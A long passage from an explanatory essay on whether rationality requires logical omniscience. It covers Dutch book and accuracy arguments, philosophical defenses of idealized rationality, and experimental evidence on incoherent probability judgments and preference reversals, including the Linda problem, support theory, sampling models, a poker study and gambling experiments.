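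The case of the remote digit of π is similar. If a bettor gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, a bookmaker can buy ten $1 tickets from her, one on each digit, at 10 cents each. He pays $1 and collects $1. To make a profit, he has to know something about the digit.

An intermediate case makes Hacking's reply harder to accept. Ben, who had to choose between $5 and a ticket on a randomly drawn number, does not know the rule about divisibility by 3. He has a credence of one-third that the number is divisible by 3 but a credence of one-half that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A bookmaker who knows the rule sells Ben a $1 ticket on the digits for 50 cents and buys one on divisibility from him for 33 cents. The bookmaker gains 17 cents whatever the number is. His only advantage is a piece of arithmetic that Ben could in principle have worked out for himself; he has no inside information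 about the draw. A defender of logical omniscience will say that logic differs from horse racing in just this way. But Ben would still have had to discover the rule, and a bookmaker who did not know it would see two unrelated bets.

The dispute is about what it means for a loss to be guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that writers state the second axiom in stronger and weaker versions. Some require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), others about all logical truths, and others about all necessary truths. *Dutch books coherence and logical consistency* cites the philosopher Peter Milne, who holds that in a Dutch book the bookmaker must be sure to profit on every possible outcome, not just the actual one. The paper criticizes this way of understanding the argument. A bookmaker can profit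 on every logically possible outcome but not on every outcome that the bettor has reason to take seriously.

Pettigrew argues that only the second kind of guarantee matters. If it were irrational to choose an option that is worse in the actual world, every unlucky choice would be irrational. It is also too strict to call a choice irrational because it is worse in every world consistent with the real identities of things. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, but a person who has never learned this is not irrational to bet as though they might be two people. Pettigrew sees no reason to treat logic differently. On his view, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every world the person has not yet ruled out, whether by observation, reasoning or any other means.

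He shows how this affects the axioms with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". A person who has not noticed how they are related must allow for all eight combinations of true and false. Whatever her three credences are, no bookmaker can then guarantee a profit against her, and no other credences are sure to be more accurate. Once she notices that C means "A or B", four combinations remain, and her credence in C must be at least as high as each of the others and no higher than their sum. If she then learns that A and B exclude each other, three remain, and her credence in C must equal the sum.

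The accuracy argument needs the same assumption about which worlds count. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, adds the more basic objection that accuracy and rationality are different. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, being certain that it was true would have been perfectly accurate but irrational.

The Dutch book and accuracy arguments give strong support for consistency among claims whose logical relations a person can see. They support a requirement of logical omniscience only if one assumes from the start that the possible states of the world she must consider are the logically consistent ones. Philosophers who think rationality requires omniscience therefore need a further reason.

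### Idealization as simplification

One defense is that logical omniscience is an idealization, which the theory does not seriously require of anyone. Physicists similarly ignore friction, and population models allow fractional numbers of animals. Yap's *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology* defends the logically omniscient agents of epistemic logic this way, as parts of a descriptive model rather than examples for people to follow.

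Robert Stalnaker examined this defense in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He pointed out that a logically omniscient agent has no use for deductive reasoning, since it already believes everything it could deduce. The idealization therefore distorts any situation in which people reason, much as ignoring friction would distort a study of brakes, though not of a falling stone. A theory of belief should explain situations in which people reason.

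The best reply is that many problems are more like the stone. Pettigrew mentions a statistician who has two hypotheses about a coin and tosses it twenty times. She can list the hypotheses and the possible results and easily see how they are related, so assuming that she sees every consequence does no harm. He notes that Bayesians first applied their theory to problems of this kind. The reply justifies the idealization where logic is easy, but not for a bet on π or an unproved theorem.

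### An ideal of perfect rationality

A more ambitious defense treats logical omniscience as part of being rational. William Talbott reports that most Bayesians regard it as "an ideal to which human beings can only more or less approximate". The philosopher Richard Foley objected that knowing every ordinary fact would be an ideal in the same sense, but nobody thinks rationality requires it.

David Christensen answered this objection in 2004 with an example about bears. Cherry and Kelly are both confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly is also confident that she is near one, but Cherry doesn't know that Kelly is. Neither of them concludes that Kelly is in danger. Cherry lacks a fact, which isn't a failure of rationality, but Kelly has made a serious mistake. Christensen argued that someone who eliminated every mistake of this sort would, in the limit, be logically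 omniscient.

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, supports the contrast with a thought experiment about a deceiving demon. If the demon makes a woman see trees that are not there, she is mistaken but still rational, whereas if it makes contradictions seem true to her, it has damaged her rationality. Smithies explains the difference by arguing that logical truths themselves justify people in believing them, so everyone has that justification, whether or not they have found a proof.

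Neither Christensen nor Smithies thinks that people deserve blame for falling short. Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess. Garry Kasparov was an excellent player who did not play perfectly, and measuring him against a standard that no human can meet is not odd. Smithies distinguishes ideal standards from ordinary ones, which allow for human limits and tolerate some logical ignorance.

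An example from Schwarz's textbook shows how the ideal and ordinary standards differ. Someone offers you £100 if you can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457", and it follows from simple facts you already know that this answer is correct. If you stay silent, you fail by the ideal standard but have done nothing wrong by the ordinary one.

However, a fair standard for judging people's beliefs can still be a poor guide to what they should believe. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, a perfectly rational person is certain of it. A mathematician who made herself certain without a proof would match the ideal on this point but would be less reasonable than before. Smithies can explain this because he distinguishes having a justification from basing a belief on it, and he holds that people often can't base their beliefs on the justifications they have.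 But it follows that people should not simply try to hold the beliefs an ideal agent would hold.

### Respecting only what one can know

Dogramaci also rejects the ideal. He says "ideally rational" can describe either a thinker with unlimited memory, time and computing power or a thinker who follows every norm of rationality. Omniscience might be expected of the first, but Dogramaci sees no reason why a thinker who follows every norm should also have unlimited capacities. "Calculate faster!" might be good advice, but he does not count it as a norm of rationality. He admits that he has no further argument for this and relies on the reader's understanding of the concept.

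Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake differently. Harman advised people not to clutter their minds with pointless consequences of their beliefs, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese", but he added that a person must accept a consequence she recognizes if she is interested in it or ought to be. Kelly ought to be interested in whether a bear is about to attack her, and the inference takes one step. Most people have no such interest in Fermat's Last Theorem. Dogramaci also thinks this undermines the comparison with chess, because a player has to make a move on each turn, while a believer can usually leave a question alone.

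Dogramaci replaces the usual axioms with norms based on a suggestion of Hacking's. A person who has considered a claim, or ought to have, must be certain of it only if she is in a position to know it. If she is in a position to know that two claims are not both true, her credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of her credences in each. Dogramaci also adds norms for reasoning, which require a person who considers a proof that puts her in a position to know a theorem to become certain of the theorem on the basis of that proof. Savage's bettor may therefore keep a credence of 0.1 in each possible value of a digit of π until she has calculated it.

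Dogramaci refers to what a person can know rather than what seems possible to her, because he worries that a norm based on what seems possible would require nothing. If a man gives rain a credence of 0.5, snow 0.5, and "rain or snow" 0.75, one could always excuse him by saying that he thinks it might both rain and snow. Pettigrew, whose own theory faces this worry, replies that a person can rule something out and still fail to adjust her credence. Pettigrew has proved one formula many times while teaching logic, and if some slip left him only half confident of it, he would violate the norm.

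The best reply on behalf of the ideal is that, in first-order logic, a chain of simple inferences leads to every consequence of a person's beliefs. If she must make each simple inference, she must eventually reach all of them. Dogramaci blocks this by requiring an inference only when the person is or ought to be interested in its conclusion, and nobody has an interest in most of the conclusions along the way. That works for someone who doesn't care about Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is less clear that it works for a mathematician who does. If she ought to be interested in whatever would lead her to the answer, she ought to be interested in every line of the proof, and she is again required to be omniscient about the questions she cares about.

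Dogramaci could answer that she does not know which lines those are. That seems right, but it depends heavily on a distinction he leaves vague. He explains simple consequences only through examples, such as a single "if p then q; p; so q", and does not analyze what it is to be in a position to know. He excuses the bettor who has not computed a remote digit and condemns Kelly for overlooking the bear, but it is unclear how his theory applies to the many inferences of three, ten or fifty steps between those cases.

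## How inconsistent are people's degrees of belief?

The inference from "A and B" to A is about as short as an inference can be. A person who gives "A and B" a higher credence than A is therefore incoherent even by the lenient norms that Dogramaci proposes in place of logical omniscience. Psychologists have found that people often report such credences, sometimes in large majorities.

### The conjunction fallacy

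The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students then ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable. Five were fillers, such as that she works in a bookstore and takes yoga classes. The other three were:

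- Linda is active in the feminist movement.
- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Yet 89 percent of the students with no training in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". Training made almost no difference. The figure was 90 percent for graduate and medical students who had taken statistics, and 85 percent for doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy.

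Their explanation was that people asked how probable something is often judge its "representativeness" instead, meaning how well it fits a stereotype. Another group of students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and 85 percent put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. An extra detail can make a description fit Linda better, but it can never make the description more likely to be true.

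Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice the mistake once the two statements stood side by side. When that failed, they tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations":

| Task | People | Share who favored "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
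| Choose which statement to bet on, for a prize of $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

The result hardly changed when people rated each statement separately instead of choosing between them. This deals with the objection that people who have to choose between "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" may assume that the first means a bank teller who is not a feminist, since the question would otherwise be too trivial to ask. Someone rating the statements separately has no reason to read it that way. Asking people to bet helped more. Tversky and Kahneman conjectured that betting made some people think about when one bet would pay and the other would not.

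They also asked 58 students which of two arguments was more convincing. The first was that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The second was that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles an active feminist more than a bank teller. Sixty-five percent of the students chose the second argument.

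Expert knowledge of the subject did not prevent such errors either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories, including one of a woman with a blood clot in her lung after gallbladder surgery. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five such cases, an average of 91 percent ranked the unusual symptom as less likely than its combination with a typical one. When asked whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one, which would have excused the ranking, 60 of the 62 physicians who answered said they had not.

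### Is the wording to blame?

Critics have objected that the people in these experiments reason well but understand the words differently from the experimenters. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that both "probability" and "and" are ambiguous. If a host invites "friends and colleagues", a guest need not be both. Someone who understands "bank tellers and feminists" the same way is thinking of everyone who is either, and is right to consider that group larger than the group of bank tellers.

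One of the original experiments is hard to explain this way. In 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people what was likely to happen if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Seventy-two percent thought he was more likely to "lose the first set but win the match" than to lose the first set. The word "but" does not naturally join two groups as "and" can. They also showed 56 other students possible set-by-set results and asked which descriptions fit each one. Nearly all of these students counted a match as "lose the first set but win the match" only when Borg did both, and they counted every such match as one in which he lost the first set.

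Critics also objected to asking for probabilities at all. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people commit the fallacy much less often when they estimate how many people out of 100 fit a description. Hertwig held that such frequency questions eliminate the error, and Kahneman disagreed. In 2001 they published an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda were "bank tellers", how many were "bank tellers and feminists", and how many were "bank tellers and are feminists". The last phrase is awkward but harder to read as including people who are only one or the other. Kahneman predicted that participants would give higher numbers for both combinations than for "bank tellers", while Hertwig predicted that "and are" would remove the effect.

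The three experiments did not settle the matter, so Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people recruited online (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). They registered their predictions and analyses in advance. The table gives the participants' average answers.

| Of 100 people like Linda, how many are... | 2001, first experiment | 2001, second | 2001, third | 2021 |
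|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Only the second experiment of 2001 went as Hertwig had predicted. It was also the only one without filler questions, which may encourage people to compare the descriptions. Chandrashekar and colleagues left out the fillers too, but their participants still assigned about twice as many people to each combination as to "bank tellers". Changing "and" to "and are" made no detectable difference.

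But the effect disappeared for a second character, James, who came from a bohemian family, dropped out of college, and traveled to Asia to learn crafts. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and that about 15 were Republicans and artists, regardless of how the question was worded. The results for James had also varied in 2001. Representativeness should have produced the effect for James as it did for Linda, since he seems a likely artist and an unlikely Republican.

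Each person in the replication answered only one version of the Linda question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The averages show that a description can raise estimates for a smaller group. Only the 1983 experiments, in which the same person judged both statements, show that individuals are incoherent. Together, the studies suggest that wording affects how often people commit the fallacy but does not create it, and that the rate of 85 percent or more for Linda is not typical of conjunctions.

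People also do better with other simple inferences. Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, asked people how confident they were in statements about a character, including some built with "or" and "if". Some answers are coherent by luck. If a person gives A a credence of 0.6, any credence from 0.6 to 1 in "A or B" is coherent, so someone who answered at random would be coherent 40 percent of the time. After subtracting this chance rate, Cruz and colleagues found that people were coherent more often than chance would explain on every type of inference except the one from "A and B" to A, when it was tested with a description like Linda's. It made no difference whether people judged the two statements separately or judged one as a conclusion drawn from the other.

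### When the parts exceed the whole

People also give the same claim different credences depending on how much detail its description contains. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. They asked people, including experienced mechanics, to estimate the probabilities of various reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram grouped all causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine into a single catch-all, people gave that group an average probability of 0.22. When the diagram named some of these causes, such as the ignition system, people gave the same set of causes 0.44. The mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, but they gave the possibility too little weight when the diagram did not mention it.

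Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such cases in 1994, which they called support theory. They attached probabilities to descriptions, not to the events described. Each description has a degree of support, written s, which is a number for the strength of the evidence that the person can muster for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

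To unpack a description is to replace it with a list of its parts. According to the theory, unpacking can raise support and never lowers it, and judging the parts one by one can raise the total further. For causes of death, this means that

s(natural causes) ≤ s(heart disease, cancer or another natural cause) ≤ s(heart disease) + s(cancer) + s(another natural cause).

Suppose a person's support is 6 for "natural causes" and 4 for "unnatural causes". She judges the probability of a natural death to be 6/10, or 0.6. If the list of diseases reminds her of cases she had overlooked and raises her support for natural causes to 9, her judgment becomes 9/13, or about 0.69, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. This violates "respect for logical equivalence", the condition that Lipman derived from expected utility.

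Tversky and Koehler found larger differences when people judged each part separately. Students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. They gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, which add up to 73 percent.

Later experiments found that unpacking a description within a single question sometimes lowers its judged probability, which contradicts one of the theory's inequalities. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) suggests that the effect depends on which parts the question names. If it names common kinds of lawyer, such as tax and corporate lawyers, people find examples easily. If it names rare kinds, people start by looking for examples that are hard to find and end up with a lower estimate than for "lawyer" alone.

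### Incoherence from a noisy memory

Representativeness and support theory both assume that people don't calculate probabilities. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people do estimate probabilities correctly, except for random errors of memory. On their account, a person judges the probability of rain on a random day by recalling some days and working out what share of them were rainy. For each day she recalls, there is a small chance d that she misreads the memory and counts a dry day as rainy or a rainy day as dry.

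Let P be the probability she would arrive at with perfect recall of unlimited cases. A remembered day counts as rainy if it was rainy and she reads it correctly, which has probability (1 − d)P, or if it was dry and she misreads it, which has probability d(1 − P). The sum is her average judgment:

(1 − 2d)P + d.

If d is 0.1, her average estimate is 0.1 for an impossible event, 0.9 for a certain one, and 0.5 for an event with a probability of 0.5. When rain is rare, there are more dry days to misread than rainy ones, so errors pull her estimate toward the middle. Psychologists had observed this pull long before and called it conservatism.

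Zhu and colleagues derive the same pull without any misreading. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person also remembers or imagines a sample of cases, but she knows that a small sample is unreliable. They use the example of throwing a ball at a coconut on a stick. Someone who can recall only one throw, which succeeded, would be rash to conclude that she always succeeds. She therefore combines the sample with a prior expectation about what probabilities are like. Mathematically, this comes to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. If M of her N cases are successes, she reports (M + β)/(N + 2β). With β = 1, one success in one throw leads to an estimate of 2/3, not 1. Since M is N·P on average, her average judgment is

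(N·P + β) / (N + 2β).

Suppose that she draws eight samples for each question and β is 1. Two events, A and B, exclude each other and have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2:

| | Probability | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | (0.8 + 1)/10 = 0.18 |
| B | 0.2 | (1.6 + 1)/10 = 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.3 | (2.4 + 1)/10 = 0.34 |

The judgments of A and B add up to 0.44, which is 0.10 more than the judgment of the whole. The noise model with d = 0.1 gives the same three averages. The two formulas agree whenever d = β/(N + 2β).

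This accounts for part of the unpacking effect. Each separate judgment contains an extra d, so the estimates for three parts add up to 2d more than the estimate for the whole. The students' estimates for natural deaths differed by 15 percentage points, as they would if d were 0.075. However, the models do not explain why a single judgment changes when the question lists the parts, because the person still makes only one judgment. Zhu and colleagues think a more realistic version, in which the search for examples starts from whatever the question mentions, could explain that too.

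### Why some errors cancel

Costello and Watts saw that they could test their model on combinations of judgments without knowing the person's true P. In the example above, every judgment equals 0.8 times the probability, plus 0.1. Adding two judgments and subtracting one therefore leaves an extra 0.1, while adding two and subtracting two makes the extra amounts cancel.

For any two events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B". Suppose a person thinks that a random day has a 0.5 chance of being cold, a 0.3 chance of being rainy, a 0.2 chance of being both and a 0.6 chance of being at least one of them, but the judgments she gives average 0.50, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.58. Three of these averages differ from what she thinks, but together they satisfy the law exactly, because 0.50 + 0.34 and 0.26 + 0.58 both equal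 0.84.

The model therefore predicts which laws people will break, and by how much. If they split "cold" into "cold and rainy" and "cold and not rainy", their two judgments should add up to d more than their judgment of "cold". If they split "cold or rainy" into its three parts, the surplus should be 2d. Costello and Watts asked people for many judgments like these about the weather. The balanced combinations came out near zero on average, and the unbalanced ones were reliably above zero. This is impressive evidence for the model, because the idea that people judge by resemblance doesn't imply that they would obey one law of probability and break another depending on the number of terms on each side.

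The prediction does less well in the simplest case, a claim and its denial. Each judgment gains d and loses 2d times its own probability, so the gains and losses cancel and the two judgments should add up to 1. Much of the earlier data agrees. But *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026) cites several studies in which the judgments of "A" and "not A" added up to more than 1. Both models assume symmetrical errors, which would not raise the sum above 1 on average.

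Explaining the conjunction fallacy also requires an extra assumption. Suppose Linda has a 0.05 chance of being a bank teller and a 0.04 chance of being a feminist bank teller. If a person draws eight samples for each question, the average estimates are 0.14 and 0.132, which are in the right order. Individual estimates vary, so the person will sometimes get the order wrong, but not in 85 percent of cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for a conjunction because they have to check two things about each sample. With three samples, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" rises to (0.12 + 1)/5, or about 0.22. Costello and Watts get a similar result by assuming more noise for conjunctions.

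That assumption has some independent support, since people's judgments of conjunctions do vary more from one occasion to the next. But as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't explain why people commit the fallacy more often when they choose between the two statements than when they estimate the probability of each. One would expect the opposite, because a person who compares the statements could easily check both against the same samples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may draw separate samples even when they compare the statements, and draw more samples when they have to give a precise number.

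### Telling the two models apart

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict the same average judgments except on questions that contain an "if". Under the noise model, someone judging how likely frost is if the day is icy counts the icy days in her sample and works out what share of them were frosty, misreading whether some days were icy or frosty. Under the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only icy days, then adjusts the share that are frosty as she would for any other question.

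The law of total probability links such judgments to ordinary ones. The probability of frost equals the probability of frost if it is icy times the probability of ice, plus the probability of frost if it is not icy times the probability of no ice. Under the noise model, a person's judgments satisfy this law on average, because she also reads every day that she reads as frosty as either icy or not icy, even when she misreads it. Under the Bayesian sampler, average judgments can violate the law. Suppose ice has a probability of 0.2, and frost has a probability of 0.8 on icy days and 0.05 on others, which makes 0.2 overall. With N = 8 and β = 1, the average judgments are 0.26 for ice, 0.74 for frost on icy days, 0.14 for frost on other days and 0.26 for frost overall. Given the first three judgments, the law requires the last to be 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.14 × (1 − 0.26), or about 0.30.

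Zhu and colleagues tested this with 59 people, most of them students, who judged the chances of "icy" and "frosty" weather in England, and of "normal" and "typical" weather. The models' predictions differ most for pairs like these, which closely go together. For each pair, the researchers computed four combinations of the judgments that should all be zero according to the noise model. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts, above zero for the rare weather and below zero for the common weather. The sampler also best described the average answers of 40 of the 59 people, against 18 for the noise model and one for a model with no adjustment.

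A second experiment, with 84 people and loosely related pairs such as "cold" and "rainy", did not distinguish between the models on these combinations. When Zhu and colleagues looked at individual answers instead of averages, the sampler had an advantage only if they assumed that people draw few samples. In the second experiment, the noise model did better once they allowed 24 or more samples. They also point out that the noise model could be repaired by assuming that people imagine only the icy days. The evidence therefore counts against one account of how people answer questions with "if" much more than it counts against the idea that noise makes people incoherent.

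The range of individual answers may be a better test. Castillo and colleagues explain that in the noise model, noise affects each sample as a person draws it, while the Bayesian sampler adjusts the total afterward. With eight samples and β = 1, a person following the Bayesian sampler always gives an answer from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the noise model, she will sometimes read all eight samples the same way and answer 0 or 1.

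### Are the beliefs incoherent, or only the answers?

In both models, a person's incoherent answers come from a coherent set of probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the models to a person's judgments about ice and frost, they assumed that she had definite, coherent probabilities for all four combinations of the two. Someone could conclude that her credences are coherent and that she merely reports them badly.

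This seems too generous. In the Bayesian sampler, people can access their probabilities only by drawing samples, so a person deciding whether to take a bet has to use the same kind of estimate she gives an experimenter. If she values the tickets on A, B and "A or B" in the earlier example at 18, 26 and 34 cents, a bookmaker can sell her the first two, buy the third from her, and keep 10 cents whatever happens. If a credence is whatever guides a person's choices, her credences are incoherent, even if an ideal observer could work out a coherent set from how she samples.

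Zhu and colleagues do not regard this incoherence as a serious fault. They argue that people who rely on small samples can hardly be coherent anyway, since they draw different samples for different questions, and that the adjustment makes their estimates more accurate. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that more than 25,000 observations are needed to be practically sure of estimating a probability to within 0.02, which is more than anyone can recall. Their defense appears to conflict with Joyce's argument that incoherence makes a person's beliefs less accurate.

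The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a person can adjust for small samples and still be coherent on average if she divides the imaginary cases consistently. If she adds one imaginary case of A, one of B and one of neither to her eight samples, she must add two imaginary cases of "A or B". Her average judgments are then 1.8/11, 2.6/11 and 4.4/11, and the first two add up to the third. Zhu and colleagues describe this method and admit that it takes no complicated calculation. They suggest that people don't use it because it is often unclear whether a question concerns a single event or a combination, and using one formula for every question is simpler. That is plausible, but it means that accuracy explains only why people adjust their estimates toward the middle, and that they do so incoherently for the sake of simplicity.

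### Are more coherent people more accurate?

A person can be perfectly coherent and badly misinformed, so Joyce's argument does not imply that coherent people will be more accurate than others. Some psychologists have concluded that coherence has little practical use. When researchers asked 125 professional economists about the risks of prostate cancer and the reliability of a test for it, those who gave more coherent answers were no more accurate. Another study found that more expert doctors made more accurate estimates than less expert doctors, but their estimates were no more coherent.

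Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, looked for the connection in poker, where the correct probabilities are known. They used a website for research participants to recruit 45 people who had never played and 37 who had played a little, and recruited 186 experts through the main online forum for professional players. In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game, the dealer turns up three shared cards, called the flop. The participants estimated how many of 1,000 flops would have certain features, with at most a minute per question.

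The questions came in sets of three that covered every possibility, such as whether the cards of a flop belong to three different suits, two or one. Out of 1,000 flops, about 398 have three suits, 551 have two and 52 have one. Suppose a player answers 450, 500 and 150. Her answers add up to 1,100, so her incoherence score is 0.1, the difference between the sum of her probabilities and 1. That is also the most a bookmaker could be certain of winning from her for each pound bet. Her inaccuracy score is the sum of her three errors, about 0.2.

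Zhu and colleagues compared a person's coherence on one set of questions with her accuracy on another. They used different sets because perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so scores from the same answers would be related automatically. There were six sets, three about cards and three about drawing colored balls from an urn with the same probabilities as the card questions, which made 30 comparisons for each group. More coherent people were significantly more accurate in 25 of these comparisons for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts. They were not significantly less accurate in any comparison. As a group, the experts were more coherent and more accurate than the rest.

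Experience of poker does not seem to explain the connection, since it appeared among people who had never played. It also hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues allowed for how often each person had played in the past year, or for how well they understood gambling odds. And nobody did better with cards than with colored balls, even among the few who thought the two tasks were different. (Most people noticed that the tasks were the same or very similar, which weakens this last point.)

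Zhu and colleagues prefer to explain the result by how many samples people draw. For a set of three answers that cover every possibility, the Bayesian sampler with β = 1 gives an average total of (N + 3)/(N + 2). This is 1.33 for someone who draws one sample per question and 1.08 for someone who draws ten. The person who draws ten is also more accurate, because larger samples reflect the true probabilities better and she adjusts them less. Some people may draw more samples because they have better memories or try harder.

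The model may also explain why earlier studies found no relation between coherence and accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues simulated the study of economists, the two were related, but so weakly (a correlation of 0.09) that a study of that size would detect the relation only about one time in five. They don't claim that their model is the only one that fits. The experts were also volunteers from an online forum, and only 306 of the 906 who began the survey finished it, so those who did may have been unusually careful.

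Even with these reservations, the poker study is good evidence that coherence and accuracy tend to go together in the same people. It isn't evidence that a person could become more accurate just by making her answers add up. The player who answered 450, 500 and 150 couldn't tell from those answers alone which one to change. She could make them add up by lowering the last to 50, which is nearly right, or by lowering the first to 350, which would leave her total error almost unchanged.

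## How inconsistent are people's preferences and valuations?

A question about preferences usually has no correct answer, unlike a question about poker, which anyone can answer by counting cards. If one person would sell a lottery ticket for $4 and another wants $8 for the same ticket, neither has made a mistake. Psychologists and economists therefore look for errors in preferences by comparing a person's answers with each other, often by asking for the same preference in two ways.

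### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of gambles like this one:

| Gamble | Win | Lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. According to expected utility theory, this price is the amount of money that a person values exactly as much as the bet. A student who prefers the safer bet should therefore ask more for it. The table shows what happened across six pairs:

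| | Asked more for the safer bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer bet over the long shot, they still asked a higher price for the long shot 83 percent of the time. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. When students chose the long shot, they asked more for the safer bet only 6 percent of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose the safer bet. On a scale from 1 for a slight preference to 4 for a very strong one, students rated their preference for the safer bet at about 3, whether or not they contradicted it, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

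Lichtenstein and Slovic also considered whether the students had a single ranking of each pair and simply made random mistakes. If a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and sometimes slips when choosing and sometimes when pricing, the four percentages in the table determine p(1 − p). This product can't be larger than 0.25, but the results of all three experiments required values of about 0.27 or more, so random slips of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

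Their own explanation was that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. A choice between two bets has no such obvious starting point. Adjusting too little matters less for the safer bet, which nearly always pays its prize. In the first experiment, students priced the safer bets 7 cents below their expected value on average, and the long shots $3.56 above it.

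A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. More people priced the long shot higher when its prize was larger relative to the other bet's prize (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected the choices but not the prices. The students in this experiment named the most they would pay for each bet. They reversed after 51 percent of their choices of the safer bet, less often than people who named selling prices. Expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what the person stands to win or lose, but it allows none with selling prices.

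The third experiment used real money and only 14 students, whom the researchers trained one at a time. After a student named a selling price for a bet, a roulette wheel determined an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. A student does best by naming what the bet is worth to him, because a higher price could make him miss an offer he would like and a lower one could make him sell for too little. The students answered every question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. Even so, six of them reversed every time they chose the safer bet, and five others did so sometimes.

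Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded one student's answers in detail. Three times he chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But he priced the bet he had chosen at 400 points each time, and the bet he had rejected higher, at 500, 650 and 550.

The researchers then interviewed 11 of the students and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how a trader could use their answers as a money pump, and two refused to change anything. One student agreed that his two ways of evaluating bets conflicted but thought they were "sound enough" for betting. Lichtenstein and Slovic had some sympathy with this, because rough methods save effort and few people outside the laboratory are trying to exploit them.

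Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers played with their own money. They report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that the gamblers also reversed their preferences, even on bets that they would lose on average. These gamblers may be a better guide to how people handle money than students playing for small sums.

Economists were skeptical of preference reversals. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". But as Collins and James (2015) note, the effect survived their changes to the method. It even seemed stronger when people played for real money, although some economists now doubt the way of measuring reversals that this comparison depends on.

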